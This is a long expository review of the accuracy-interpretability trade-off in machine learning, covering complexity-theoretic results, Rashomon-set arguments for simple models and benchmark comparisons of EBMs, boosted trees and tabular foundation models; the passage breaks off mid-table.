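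In some cases, the only obstacle to an accurate interpretable model is the computation needed to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues take an example from a textbook: rules of the form "approve the loan if A, or B, or C", where each letter stands for several yes-or-no conditions joined by "and". People can read such rules. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule in reasonable time as the number of features grows, even if a perfect one exists.

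An algorithm can avoid this problem by searching for a different form of rule. Each of the original rules is equivalent to a long list of requirements, all of which an applicant must meet. Each requirement has the form "a or b or c", with one condition taken from each of A, B and C. With 50 features, each of which can appear as it is or negated, there are 100³, or a million, possible requirements. The algorithm starts with all of them and crosses out every one that some approved applicant fails to meet. This is quick, but the remaining list may be far too long to read. The bound on the number of training cases also grows with the cube of the number of features, instead of in direct proportion.

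Here the readable and unreadable model classes both contain a perfect rule, so requiring the readable form adds no approximation error. A team with a deadline would still find the unreadable model more accurate. Rudin accepts that constrained problems are usually harder and take expertise as well as computing time, but she argues that both are worth spending on high-stakes decisions because a flawed model would be worse.

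### A price for building the model in steps

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) bases its description of models on how people read them, which is one weight at a time for a linear model and one question at a time for a tree. It describes a model by a path that starts from an empty model and makes one change at each step. For a linear model, a step changes one weight, and for a tree, it splits one leaf in two.

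If only the number of steps matters, this reproduces the usual counts of weights or splits. They think these counts miss something, and they show it with a toy model that predicts a child's age from height and weight. The features are on a standard scale and closely correlated. The best model is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

with a mean squared error of 0.25. Someone who explains height first passes through a model with an error of 1.13. Someone who explains weight first passes through a model that makes heavier children younger, with an error of 4.74, which is worse than the empty model's 2.04. Both paths have two steps and end in the same place, but the path through height makes more sense on the way.

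They therefore score a path by adding up the errors of the models along it:

interpretability loss = γ × error after step 1 + γ² × error after step 2 + …

A model's interpretability loss is the lowest loss of any path of steps leading to it. A low γ favours models that make sense early on, while a high γ favours models with few steps. The price of interpretability is the Pareto frontier between this loss and the final model's error.

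The accuracy given up for interpretability depends heavily on γ, as the toy example shows. A greedy learner picks the best possible first step and then the best second step from there, with errors of 0.42 and 0.39. With γ at 1, its loss is 0.81. The two-step path through height to the best model has a loss of 1.38, and a three-step detour lowers this only to about 1.28. The greedy model is therefore easier to follow but less accurate, which is a trade-off. With γ at 10, the greedy model's loss is 43.2 and the best model's is 36.3, so the best model is both more accurate and easier to follow, and there is no trade-off between the two models.

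On real data, Bertsimas and colleagues began with a model that predicts the average test scores of Californian schools from the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Its error was 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model. They reduced the error to 0.097 in four steps: adding district income, adjusting the weight on lunches, adding the share of English learners, and adding spending per pupil. A greedy learner would have skipped the first step because it barely changed the error, but that step prepared for the later ones.

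In that example, the restriction increased the error by 0.002. This figure applies only to linear models and one definition of interpretability, and it comes from the data used to fit the models. A restriction can't improve the fit to that data, so the method can't detect the benefit shown in the first half of the table above. The interpretability loss also includes the final model's error, so the two axes overlap, as they do in Margot and Luta's score.

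### A theorem that every simple model can be improved

The case analysis allows for a simple model to outperform a more complex one. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that every simple predictor can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. This result seems to rule out that possibility, but much depends on how the paper defines "simple".

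The setting is a school, employer or lender that ranks applicants and accepts the top ones. Each applicant has a true value, which depends on their features. A simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. At least one cell must contain people whose true values differ. Shallow decision trees work this way, as does any model that drops some features and averages over them.

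The theorem also assumes that one group is disadvantaged. People with the same features have the same value whichever group they belong to, but the ratio of disadvantaged to advantaged people falls as value rises. Under these assumptions, for every simple model there is another model that, at every admission rate, admits people with at least as high an average value and at least as large a share from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate, it does strictly better on both.

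Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 50 advantaged and 50 disadvantaged applicants. Thirty of the advantaged and ten of the disadvantaged wrote strong essays, and only these 40 would do well. Without the essays, all applicants get the same score. If the college picks ten at random, it can expect four to do well and five to be disadvantaged. If it instead reads the essays and admits the ten disadvantaged applicants who wrote strong ones, all ten will do well.

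Their second theorem concerns the incentive a simple model gives the college to use an applicant's group. When the college read the essays, knowing the group added no information. Without essays, the average value is 0.6 among advantaged applicants and 0.2 among disadvantaged ones, so a college that wants the best students can now do better by putting every advantaged applicant first. It can expect six of the ten it admits to do well, and none of the ten will be disadvantaged.

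The better model in the first theorem isn't always the fully accurate ranking. In one example, at a certain admission rate, a model that drops one of two features admits a larger share of disadvantaged people than a ranking by true value does. Beating the simple model on both counts meant singling out the disadvantaged applicants who were strong on both features. This requires the model to use group membership, which the law sometimes forbids.

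The theorem has two large gaps as evidence for a general trade-off. First, it assumes the true values are known, so it leaves out estimation error. A real college would have to estimate the value of its new cell from however many past applicants fell into it, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention overfitting as a good reason to simplify. Second, the theorem sets no minimum on the improvement, which could be tiny and could require only one more cell. The theorem comes closest to the shrinking claim, that cutting down a model of a given kind reduces accuracy. A linear model that uses every feature and gives each kind of applicant a different score isn't "simple" in the theorem's sense, even if it is easy to read.

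### What the 2026 impossibility theorem rules out

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI system performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and that explanation is interpretable. They use a mathematical stand-in for each condition and assume nothing about the form of the model or the explanation.

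The complexity of the environment is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the right output from the input, averaged over cases. This is a form of Kolmogorov complexity. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Performance is measured by log loss. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision.

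Suzuki and Wang require only that an explanation be short, which is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient, so they don't have to say what else makes an explanation understandable. By their figures, someone who read English day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits of text. The weights of a language model with a billion parameters, small by today's standards, take up 16 billion bits in a common format. The weights describe the model perfectly faithfully, but nobody could read them.

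Leaving out a logarithmic term and a constant, their theorem is

log loss + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the environment

with everything in bits. One can see why by using the explanation to compress the right answer. The explanation gives the probability of every output, so one can devise a code in which likely outputs have short codewords. The codeword for the right answer then takes about −log of its probability. The explanation and the codeword together make up a program that prints the answer, and no program can be shorter than the shortest one. If the right answers have a complexity of a million bits and the system's log loss is 200,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs about 800,000 bits.

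The theorem applies to inherently interpretable models because a short model is a short and completely faithful explanation of itself. It implies that no short model can perform well in a complex enough environment. That would be an example of the existence claim, that for some tasks no interpretable model matches the best black box.

Showing that a real task is complex enough is difficult because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program could write good text. Their evidence is that text generation worked poorly until large language models arrived.

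The theorem has a more serious limit because it treats each input separately. A program can always print an answer by containing it word for word, so the complexity of an answer is never much greater than its length. A yes-or-no prediction is one bit long, so the theorem requires almost nothing of the explanation for a risk score or a loan decision. Suppose a model memorised a table of a million coin flips and looked them up one at a time. A complete description of that model would take about a million bits, but the explanation the theorem requires would have negligible length. For a 500-word chatbot reply, the required explanation can never be much longer than the reply. The theorem becomes demanding only when outputs are very long, such as detailed images, and predictable enough for a good system to have a low log loss.

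The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave open how short an explanation could be if it only had to be right about 99% of a system's behaviour. They conclude that developers should explain the parts of a system that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume every explanation of a large model is incomplete. Rudin agrees that a short explanation of a large model leaves something out, but she takes this as a reason to look for a model that doesn't need one.

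## Is there usually a simple model among the most accurate ones?

Researchers often find a simple model among the most accurate ones when the data are noisy tables about people, such as criminal records and credit histories. The general argument for expecting one is weaker than these findings suggest, because it assumes that simple models are not much less likely than complex ones to be accurate. The theory in the previous section can't settle whether a simple model will be among the most accurate, because it depends on the data whether a restricted class contains a model close to the best.

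### The argument and its main assumption

Rudin and her colleagues argue that many datasets probably have an accurate simple model, even if nobody has found it yet. On such datasets, a large number of models predict almost equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If those models are varied, Rudin and her colleagues reason, some of them are probably simple.

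Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, make the argument precise. They start with a class of models F, a training set and a margin θ, and define two terms:

Rashomon set = all models in F whose training loss is at most θ above the lowest in F

Rashomon ratio = number of models in the Rashomon set ÷ number of models in F

If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. For infinite classes, such as linear models with real-valued weights, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts. The ratio depends on every model in F, including the bad ones, so adding a million useless models lowers it even though all the good models are still there.

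Suppose F contains 10,000 models, of which 1% are near-optimal and 2% are simple. There are then 100 near-optimal models and 200 simple ones. The chance that the two groups don't overlap depends on how simplicity relates to accuracy:

| Assumption | Chance that no near-optimal model is simple |
|---|---|
| Simplicity is unrelated to accuracy | 13% |
| Simple models are half as likely as complex ones to be near-optimal | 36% |
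| Simplicity is unrelated to accuracy, but the 100 are really ten models in ten near-identical versions each | 82% |
| On this task, only complex models are accurate | 100% |

The first figure is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times. With 300 near-optimal models instead of 100, it falls to about 0.2%, but the last figure stays at 100%. However many good models there are, we can't conclude from their number alone that one of them is simple. Simple models overfit less, so they may be more likely than complex ones to do well on new cases, which could also help the argument.

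### What the theorems assume

Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove three results about a simple class inside a complex one, for instance single trees inside boosted trees. The first assumes that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

lowest training error among simple models ≤ lowest true error among all models + γ + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2n)

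where n is the number of training cases. With 10,000 cases and ε at 1%, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A team could therefore search only the simple class and expect to find a model that fits nearly as well as the best complex model predicts. This is useful, but it takes the existence of a good simple model for granted.

The second result is an attempt to derive that existence from the Rashomon ratio. It assumes that the simple models are a random draw from the complex class, as in the first row of the table above. If there are 100,000 simple models, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99% when 0.0053% of the complex class is good. With 1,000 simple models, the required share is 0.53%. Semenova and colleagues call this setting artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random, but suggest that it may still approximate how some simple classes are spread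 through complex ones.

Their third result replaces the lottery with two conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model that gives similar outputs, and the loss must be smooth, so that similar outputs have similar losses. Under these conditions, the more the models in the Rashomon set differ from each other, the greater the number of accurate simple models there must be.

The first of those conditions is enough to ensure that an accurate simple model exists. If every good model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best model, and that neighbour is accurate. The size of the Rashomon set then affects only how many accurate simple models there are. The condition is easiest to meet when "simple" is defined loosely. Decision trees can approximate any smooth function, but a tree that cuts each of ten features into ten bands and gives every combination its own prediction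 has ten billion leaves.

### The test on 38 datasets

No theorem could show how often real data meet these conditions, so Semenova and colleagues ran experiments. They trained five kinds of model on each of 38 classification datasets from a public repository, most with 15 to 25 features. They regarded logistic regression and CART trees as simple. The other three were random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which separate two classes with a boundary that can be highly curved).

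The class is too broad for anyone to count all its good models, so they sampled 250,000 decision trees, each seven questions deep, for each split of the data as a stand-in. They counted a tree as good if its training error was within five percentage points of the lowest that any of the five algorithms achieved.

The ratios they call large are around 10⁻³⁷%, and the small ones are 10⁻⁴⁰% or less. These numbers look absurd, but they have a simple explanation. A full tree of this depth has 128 leaves, and each leaf can predict yes or no, so a single set of questions yields 2¹²⁸ different trees. The researchers sampled only trees whose leaves had the labels that best fitted the training data, while the ratio also counts all the badly labelled ones. If every sampled tree is good, the ratio comes out at one in 2¹²⁸, or 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷%. That is exactly the figure for the Credit Card dataset. Dividing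 the other ratios by this maximum gives the share of sampled trees that were good:

| Dataset | Share of sampled trees within five points of the best | Results of the five algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 100% | similar |
| Voting | 75% | similar |
| HTRU_2 | 59% | similar |
| Mammographic Masses | 47% | similar |
| Banknote | 0.03% | accurate on new cases |
| MNIST, telling 4s from 9s | none found | accurate on new cases |
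| Monks-2 | none found | uneven or poor on new cases |
| Eye State | none found | uneven or poor on new cases |

Across the 38 datasets, wherever the ratio was large, all five algorithms scored within about five points of each other, and their test scores were within about five points of their training scores. But the algorithms also did well without a large ratio on Banknote and on the handwritten digits, where good trees were rare or absent from the sample.

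Semenova and colleagues conclude from this that a team should suspect a large Rashomon set and search for a simpler model when several algorithms perform equally well. If their performance differs, the team may have a reason to use a more complex model. This rule is most convincing when a simple method is among those that tie, but then the team already has its simple model. A tie between only forests and boosted trees is weaker evidence.

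The margin of five points also makes the results look more favourable to simple models than they are. It would count the single tree's loss to the forest on Breiman's diabetes data as a tie. Even a model that always predicts the most common outcome can belong to the Rashomon set, for example if 80% of cases have that outcome and the best model gets 84% right. The sampled trees aren't simple either, since few people could take in 128 leaves. The experiment is good evidence that many different models often perform similarly, but weaker evidence that any of them is short enough to write on an index card.

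### How noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, ask why so many models tie in accuracy. They explain in four steps how noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes, leads to simple models.

The first step is that noise makes the loss more variable. A prediction is either right or wrong, so for a model with error rate p the variance of the loss is p(1 − p), which rises as p approaches one half. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, flipping 20% of the outcomes at random raises its error rate to 26% and the variance of its loss from 0.09 to about 0.19.

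Higher variance makes training scores less reliable, which is the second step. The paper bounds the gap between true and training error for models in the true Rashomon set (the models whose true error is close to the best). The main term is

√(2 × variance × ln(number of models in the set ÷ δ) ÷ n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. In the example, the added noise raises this term by nearly half, even if the number of models stays the same.

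Third, analysts who test on held-back cases notice the gap and switch to a simpler class. The researchers simulated this on four real datasets by adding noise and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, the chosen trees became shallower. Fourth, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because the number of bad trees grows much faster with depth than the number of good ones. The paper proves this for decision trees under certain assumptions and reports the same pattern on 19 datasets.

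The third step gives the strongest reason to expect a simple model to do well, because a smaller class overfits less, as Dziugaite and colleagues described. The fourth step adds less than it seems to, because a larger class can have a lower ratio of good models and still have more of them to choose from. For example, a class of 100 models with 10 good ones has a ratio of 10%, while a class of 10,000 with 200 good ones has a ratio of only 2%. A smaller class also helps less when there is more data, so a lender with millions of records has much less reason to simplify than a clinic with five hundred, however noisy repayment is.

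Noise also directly narrows the gap between models' error rates. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 14%. Flipping 20% of the outcomes at random raises the rates to 26% and 28.4%, which reduces the gap from 4 points to 2.4. With a margin of 3 points, the worse model now enters the Rashomon set. It is still worse, but the difference matters less in practice because more of the outcomes depend on chance.

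Large Rashomon sets can also occur without much noise. The 2022 paper considers two groups whose values on one feature follow bell curves, with a model that separates them at a single threshold. If the curves are far apart, any threshold in the wide gap between them works well. If they overlap almost completely, no threshold works well and many are about equally poor. Near-best thresholds are scarcest in between, when the averages are about two standard deviations apart. The researchers checked this pattern numerically but could not prove it. The pattern fits their finding that some of the datasets with large ratios, including Voting and HTRU_2, were not noisy.

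### The case as Rudin makes it now

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, limit the argument mainly to tabular data with noisy outcomes. Within those limits, they want it to change how people practise machine learning. If many models are equally accurate, users can choose a fairer one, or one whose predicted risk never falls as the number of prior offences rises.

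Rudin used the same title for a keynote in April 2026. According to a report by INFORMS, the operations research society that hosted her (*Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models*, 2026), she blamed the belief in a trade-off on weak algorithms, as she had when reviewing Breiman's argument in 2025. Her main example was a competition on credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but her team built scoring systems that matched the black boxes and fit on a single slide.

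In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues list very small trees that they say match black-box accuracy on eight recidivism and credit datasets. The largest has ten leaves, and the one for the FICO data has five. These examples support Rudin better than the Rashomon ratios do, because each is a model that a person can read. But they all come from recidivism and credit prediction, the two kinds of task where she would most expect to find such a model.

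### Three objections

Crook and colleagues object first that the argument rests on two assumptions that lack a rigorous defence: that Rashomon sets are usually large, and that large ones contain simple models. The 2023 paper on noise, which appeared after they wrote, gives considerable support to the first assumption for noisy data. The second remains unproven in general. The 2022 theorems support it only if simple models are spread evenly or densely among the complex ones, and nobody has shown this for images or text. Crook and colleagues take Rudin to be arguing about almost every domain, but her recent claims are narrower, and this objection is much weaker against them.

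They also object that Rudin identifies interpretable models by type, even though, as Lipton also points out, a large enough tree is no longer easy to read. This is a good objection to counting every tree as simple, and it applies to the trees with 128 leaves in the 2022 experiment, but not to a tree with five leaves. The remedy is to set a maximum size, such as a number of leaves, before the search starts and then check whether any model within that limit is accurate enough.

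Their last objection is that a model can exist even if no one can find it, because finding even one optimal decision tree is computationally hard. Semenova and colleagues accept this, and say it is why they want to know in advance whether a search is worthwhile.

The best reply to this objection is software that computes Rashomon sets. Semenova and colleagues cite programs that do this for sparse trees, rule lists and GAMs. INFORMS describes how Rudin's group lists all the optimal and near-optimal trees and lets users filter them through an interactive display. A hospital could remove every tree that uses a test it doesn't offer and choose from the rest. The search is therefore often feasible for small trees on tables of modest size, though some cases remain hard.

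Even a complete list of near-optimal trees doesn't rule out a trade-off, because the program compares each tree only with the best tree of the permitted size. If that best tree is five points less accurate than a random forest, the list may contain thousands of trees that are all about five points worse than the forest. The user still has to train the forest and compare its accuracy with that of the trees to find out whether there is a gap.

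### Equal scores, different behaviour

Having many equally accurate models is also a risk, because they may be equal only on the test someone ran. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, repeatedly trained the same kind of model, changing only details such as the random starting weights. The models had nearly identical scores on ordinary held-back data but behaved quite differently on harder tests, such as corrupted photographs or retinal images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

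A simple model can have the same problem. A short rule list that ties with a network on last year's patients may not tie with it at another hospital, where either could do better. But a doctor can read the rule list before anyone uses it on a patient and reject any rule that depends on which scanner took the image, whereas the same dependence in a network could go unnoticed until it caused errors.

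Simplifying a model without losing accuracy may still not give people the understanding they wanted. If a team replaces a tree of 2,000 leaves with an equally accurate one of 200, the new tree is ten times simpler by leaf count, but its users still can't hold it in their heads. Very small models present a different problem. One tree with five leaves might predict reoffending mainly from age, and another, just as accurate, mainly from prior offences. A judge could follow either tree completely, but if she saw only the first, she might conclude that prior offences hardly matter. The second tree would show her that the data don't support that conclusion. This is why Rudin and colleagues want to measure a feature's importance across all the good models instead of in just one.

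## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

On noisy yes-or-no predictions, such as who will default on a credit card, a well-tuned interpretable model often has an AUC within one percentage point of that of the best boosted trees. The gap tends to be larger when predicting a quantity that several features determine jointly, or when the model has to be small enough for a person to memorise. Many comparisons report only which model scored higher, which can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

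### Older comparisons

In the 2000s the statistician David Hand compared simple classifiers with complex ones on public datasets. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of the complex ones, measured as improvement over a naive guess. For example, if always guessing the most common answer is wrong 40% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's predictive power is wrong 13% of the time. Hand thought results like this were a reason to prefer simple models, but the simple model in this example makes 30% more mistakes than the complex one, which may matter if each mistake costs money.

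*Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Interpretability for Predictive In Silico Modeling* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2011) compares ensembles with interpretable models on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks. The ensembles were modestly more accurate.

In medicine, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that machine learning outperformed logistic regression, on average, only in comparisons at high risk of bias. They collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies for *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning*, and split them by risk of bias, which can come, for instance, from testing a model on patients whose data were used to train it. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average difference in AUC was zero, with a margin of uncertainty of about 0.03 either way for a model with an AUC of 0.75. In the 137 at high risk, the average advantage of machine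 learning was enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

The review counts classification trees as "machine learning", although people can often read them, so it doesn't quite test black boxes. The median study also had only eight patients with the outcome for each candidate predictor, and Dziugaite and colleagues' theory suggests that a restricted model should do comparatively well with so little data.

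### Modern additive models against black boxes

Logistic regression can only give each feature a straight-line effect, so its results don't show how well an interpretable model can do. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven newer GAMs, which fit a curve to each feature, with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, in 68,500 runs in total, and also examined the plots each GAM produces. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data.

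If a GAM matches black-box models on some datasets, that is enough to refute a strict trade-off, in which interpretable models are always less accurate. GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on average.

John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argues for caution in calling GAMs interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses, because they are often not identifiable, meaning that different sets of curves can give exactly the same predictions. If a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, a GAM can attribute the whole effect of height to either column. It could even show risk rising steeply with centimetres and falling with inches. A doctor who looked at only one curve would draw different conclusions about height in each case, even though the predictions would be the same. Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, but many are closely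 related.

### The explainable boosting machine on a live benchmark

The most useful evidence on the size of the loss comes from *TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built to rank tabular models on a leaderboard they would keep up to date, not to settle the trade-off. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, excluding duplicates, artificial data, tiny datasets and tables made from images, among others. They then ran 16 models, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the GAM with pair terms described at the start.

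For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random ones, drawn from a range worked out with the model's developers where possible. They also combined each model's best settings into an ensemble. This approach avoids a common flaw in comparisons, where researchers tune their favourite model carefully and leave its rivals at their defaults.

The main score is Elo, which chess players use. A model gains points by beating others on a dataset, and a lead of 400 points means that it should win ten times for every loss. Elo depends only on who wins, so Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best method's error was than each model's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. These were the results at the launch in 2025, with tuning and ensembling:

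| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

EBM is 240 Elo points behind LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. The gap looks smaller when measured by error. Roughly, for every 100 units of error that the best method makes, LightGBM makes 109, EBM 117 and the linear models 144, so EBM's error is about 7% higher than LightGBM's.

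EBM also finished ahead of random forests, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001, so a comparison that used random forests as the standard for accuracy would show no trade-off. The result depends as much on tuning as on the choice of baseline. LightGBM with default settings has an Elo of only 1206, below that of the tuned EBM, so comparing these two versions could reverse the conclusion about which model is more accurate.

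The EBM in the table is an ensemble, which can make it harder to interpret. If the target is a quantity, averaging several additive models gives another additive model, so a person can still plot one curve for each feature, though there may be more pair terms to look at. With yes-or-no outcomes, ensembles normally average probabilities, and the result is no longer exactly additive. Ensembling doesn't explain EBM's position in the table, though. When Erickson and colleagues used only the best single setting for each model, EBM had an Elo of 1236 and LightGBM 1450, a slightly smaller gap than in the table.

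EBM does better when the task is to choose between categories. LennartPurucker's *New LBs*, a set of files for the benchmark's website, includes a separate ranking for the 38 classification datasets. There EBM is 181 points behind LightGBM instead of 240, so it must be further behind on the other 13 datasets, where the target is a quantity. The scores for individual datasets show how small a loss can be on yes-or-no tasks. These seven use AUC:

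| Task | Records | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 748 | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Customers leaving | 5,000 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Buying insurance | 9,822 | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 |
| Airline satisfaction | 129,880 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |

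EBM is never more than 0.9 points behind LightGBM, and on one task it is ahead. If predictive power is measured as AUC above 0.5, the score for random guessing, logistic regression has at least 90% of LightGBM's on five of the seven tasks, much as Hand would have expected. Logistic regression does badly at predicting which customers will leave, but EBM recovers all the accuracy lost on that task. It does so with curves for single features and terms for pairs of features, so the extra accuracy didn't require a black box.

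The last row shows why a loss shouldn't be judged by points alone. EBM is 0.9 points behind on both airline satisfaction and German credit. But on airline satisfaction, EBM misranks about 14 in 1,000 random pairs of one satisfied and one dissatisfied passenger, while LightGBM misranks about 5. Whether a model that makes nearly three times as many ranking errors is "nearly as good" depends on how serious the errors are.

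### Pretrained models have raised the standard

Boosted trees are no longer the best black boxes for many tables. They now compete with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. A user gives such a network the whole training table and the new cases, and it predicts outcomes for the new cases without further training. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) dates the arrival of these networks as serious competitors to early 2025, when the second version of the TabPFN model came out.

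When the benchmark launched, Erickson and colleagues found that these models were the strongest on small datasets. The lead has since become large. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard in June 2026, lists TabPFN-3 with an Elo of 1642 on the 36 smaller datasets and LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees there, with 1389. With a lead of 253 points, TabPFN-3 should beat LightGBM about four times out of five.

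A second benchmark, TabBench V2, supports the same conclusion. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest foundation models win on accuracy about 83% of the time on the benchmark's 189 classification tasks. That figure doesn't measure how large the wins are.

EBM trailed LightGBM in 2025, and by 2026 LightGBM trailed the pretrained models by about as much on small datasets. The two Elo gaps can't be added together, because they come from different sets of datasets and competitors. But unless EBM has improved just as quickly, the gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box has grown, even though interpretable models haven't become worse. The best-known claim of a trade-off compares the best models found so far, so it can become more or less true as either side improves.

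The pretrained models' advantage on yes-or-no tasks was still small in absolute terms in the 2025 results. On the insurance data, the tuned TabPFN had an AUC of 0.773, compared with 0.761 for both EBM and LightGBM. On German credit, its AUC was 0.792, about 0.005 above EBM and slightly below LightGBM. On blood donation, TabPFN at its default settings scored 0.755, the same as logistic regression.

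### Comparing interpretable models with each other

Interpretable models also differ from each other in accuracy. Mattia Billa and colleagues measured those differences in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, using 216 real datasets, 137 with a numeric target and 79 with a yes-or-no target. They tested nine methods on the numeric targets and seven on the yes-or-no targets, and capped the models' size where they could. Decision trees, for example, could be at most six questions deep. They included no black-box models, so their study can't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose by comparison.

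They chose not to rank the methods by interpretability because they know of no objective scale that could compare, for example, a formula with a prediction based on similar past cases. They mention that decision trees ranked low for interpretability under the criteria of Kruschel and colleagues, which most people would find odd. Instead, they count parts within a family of models: the non-zero weights of linear models and the nodes of trees.

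Polynomial terms raised accuracy, but in the other comparisons the simpler models lost little or no accuracy. The lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes many weights to zero by penalising large ones, used far fewer weights than ordinary linear regression. Its accuracy was not significantly different, though this does not prove that the two are equally accurate. The sparser trees from the program that optimises the whole tree were only slightly less accurate than standard trees.

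Symbolic regression searches for a formula, made from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, that predicts the target. When the target was a quantity, symbolic regression and EBM were the two most accurate methods, and the difference between them was not significant. A one-line formula could therefore often predict about as well as EBM's page of curves. Billa and colleagues are reluctant to say which is more interpretable, because a person may find the curves easier to understand than a formula that takes the sine of a logarithm.

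The choice of method mattered much more for predicting quantities than for yes-or-no tasks. For quantities, EBM was clearly first. Symbolic regression, polynomial regression and a GAM built from neural networks came next, and ordinary linear models and single trees were in the bottom group. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the rest overlapped too much to rank. The yes-or-no result was the same with a score that takes the predicted probabilities into account, although Billa and colleagues had suspected that it might be due to their use of a score that counts only whether each yes or no is right.

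This fits the results for EBM and LightGBM, where the gap was also smaller for classification. It suggests that a team with a yes-or-no task can often choose the form of model its users find easiest to read, as long as it tests several. Billa and colleagues could not predict from a dataset's properties which classifier would do best on it, but when the task was to estimate a quantity, they could usually predict which method would do better.

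They also tested the models on data that differed systematically from the training data, for instance by training on three quarters of the range of outcomes and testing on the rest. EBM, symbolic regression and the neural GAM were still the best at predicting quantities, while trees and polynomial models fell in the ranking. Again, they did not compare these models with black boxes. TabArena, the live benchmark, only split data at random when it launched, but by 2026 it was also publishing leaderboards for other kinds of data.

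### When nobody has chosen the features

All these datasets are tables whose columns mean something, such as age or income. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) studied a task without such columns, inferring a reviewer's rating from the text of the review. The text must be turned into numbers before a model such as logistic regression can use it.

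One way to turn text into columns is to count words. A person can read these columns, though there may be thousands of them. Another way is to run the text through a neural network and use the numbers it produces. These numbers often carry more information, but no single one means anything to a reader. Logistic regression on these numbers is a simple model with unreadable inputs, so it lacks what Lipton calls decomposability.

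Atrey and colleagues gave each such combination a composite interpretability score that draws on experts' rankings and the number of parameters. Less interpretable combinations generally predicted ratings better, though there were exceptions. Because the score is partly based on rankings, the shape of that relationship means little, for the same reasons as in Obster and colleagues' study of cyclists. The direction is more informative, and it is what one would expect if much of the difficulty of predicting from text is in finding good features, which a table's designers have usually done already.

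### What makes the loss larger

Interactions between features probably explain much of EBM's loss on quantities. An EBM can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once. These four tasks from Erickson and colleagues give the models' typical error (the root mean square), so lower is better:

| Task | Records | Linear regression | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
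| Toxicity to fish | 907 | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | 1,503 | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Activity of drug molecules | 5,742 | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.756 | not run |

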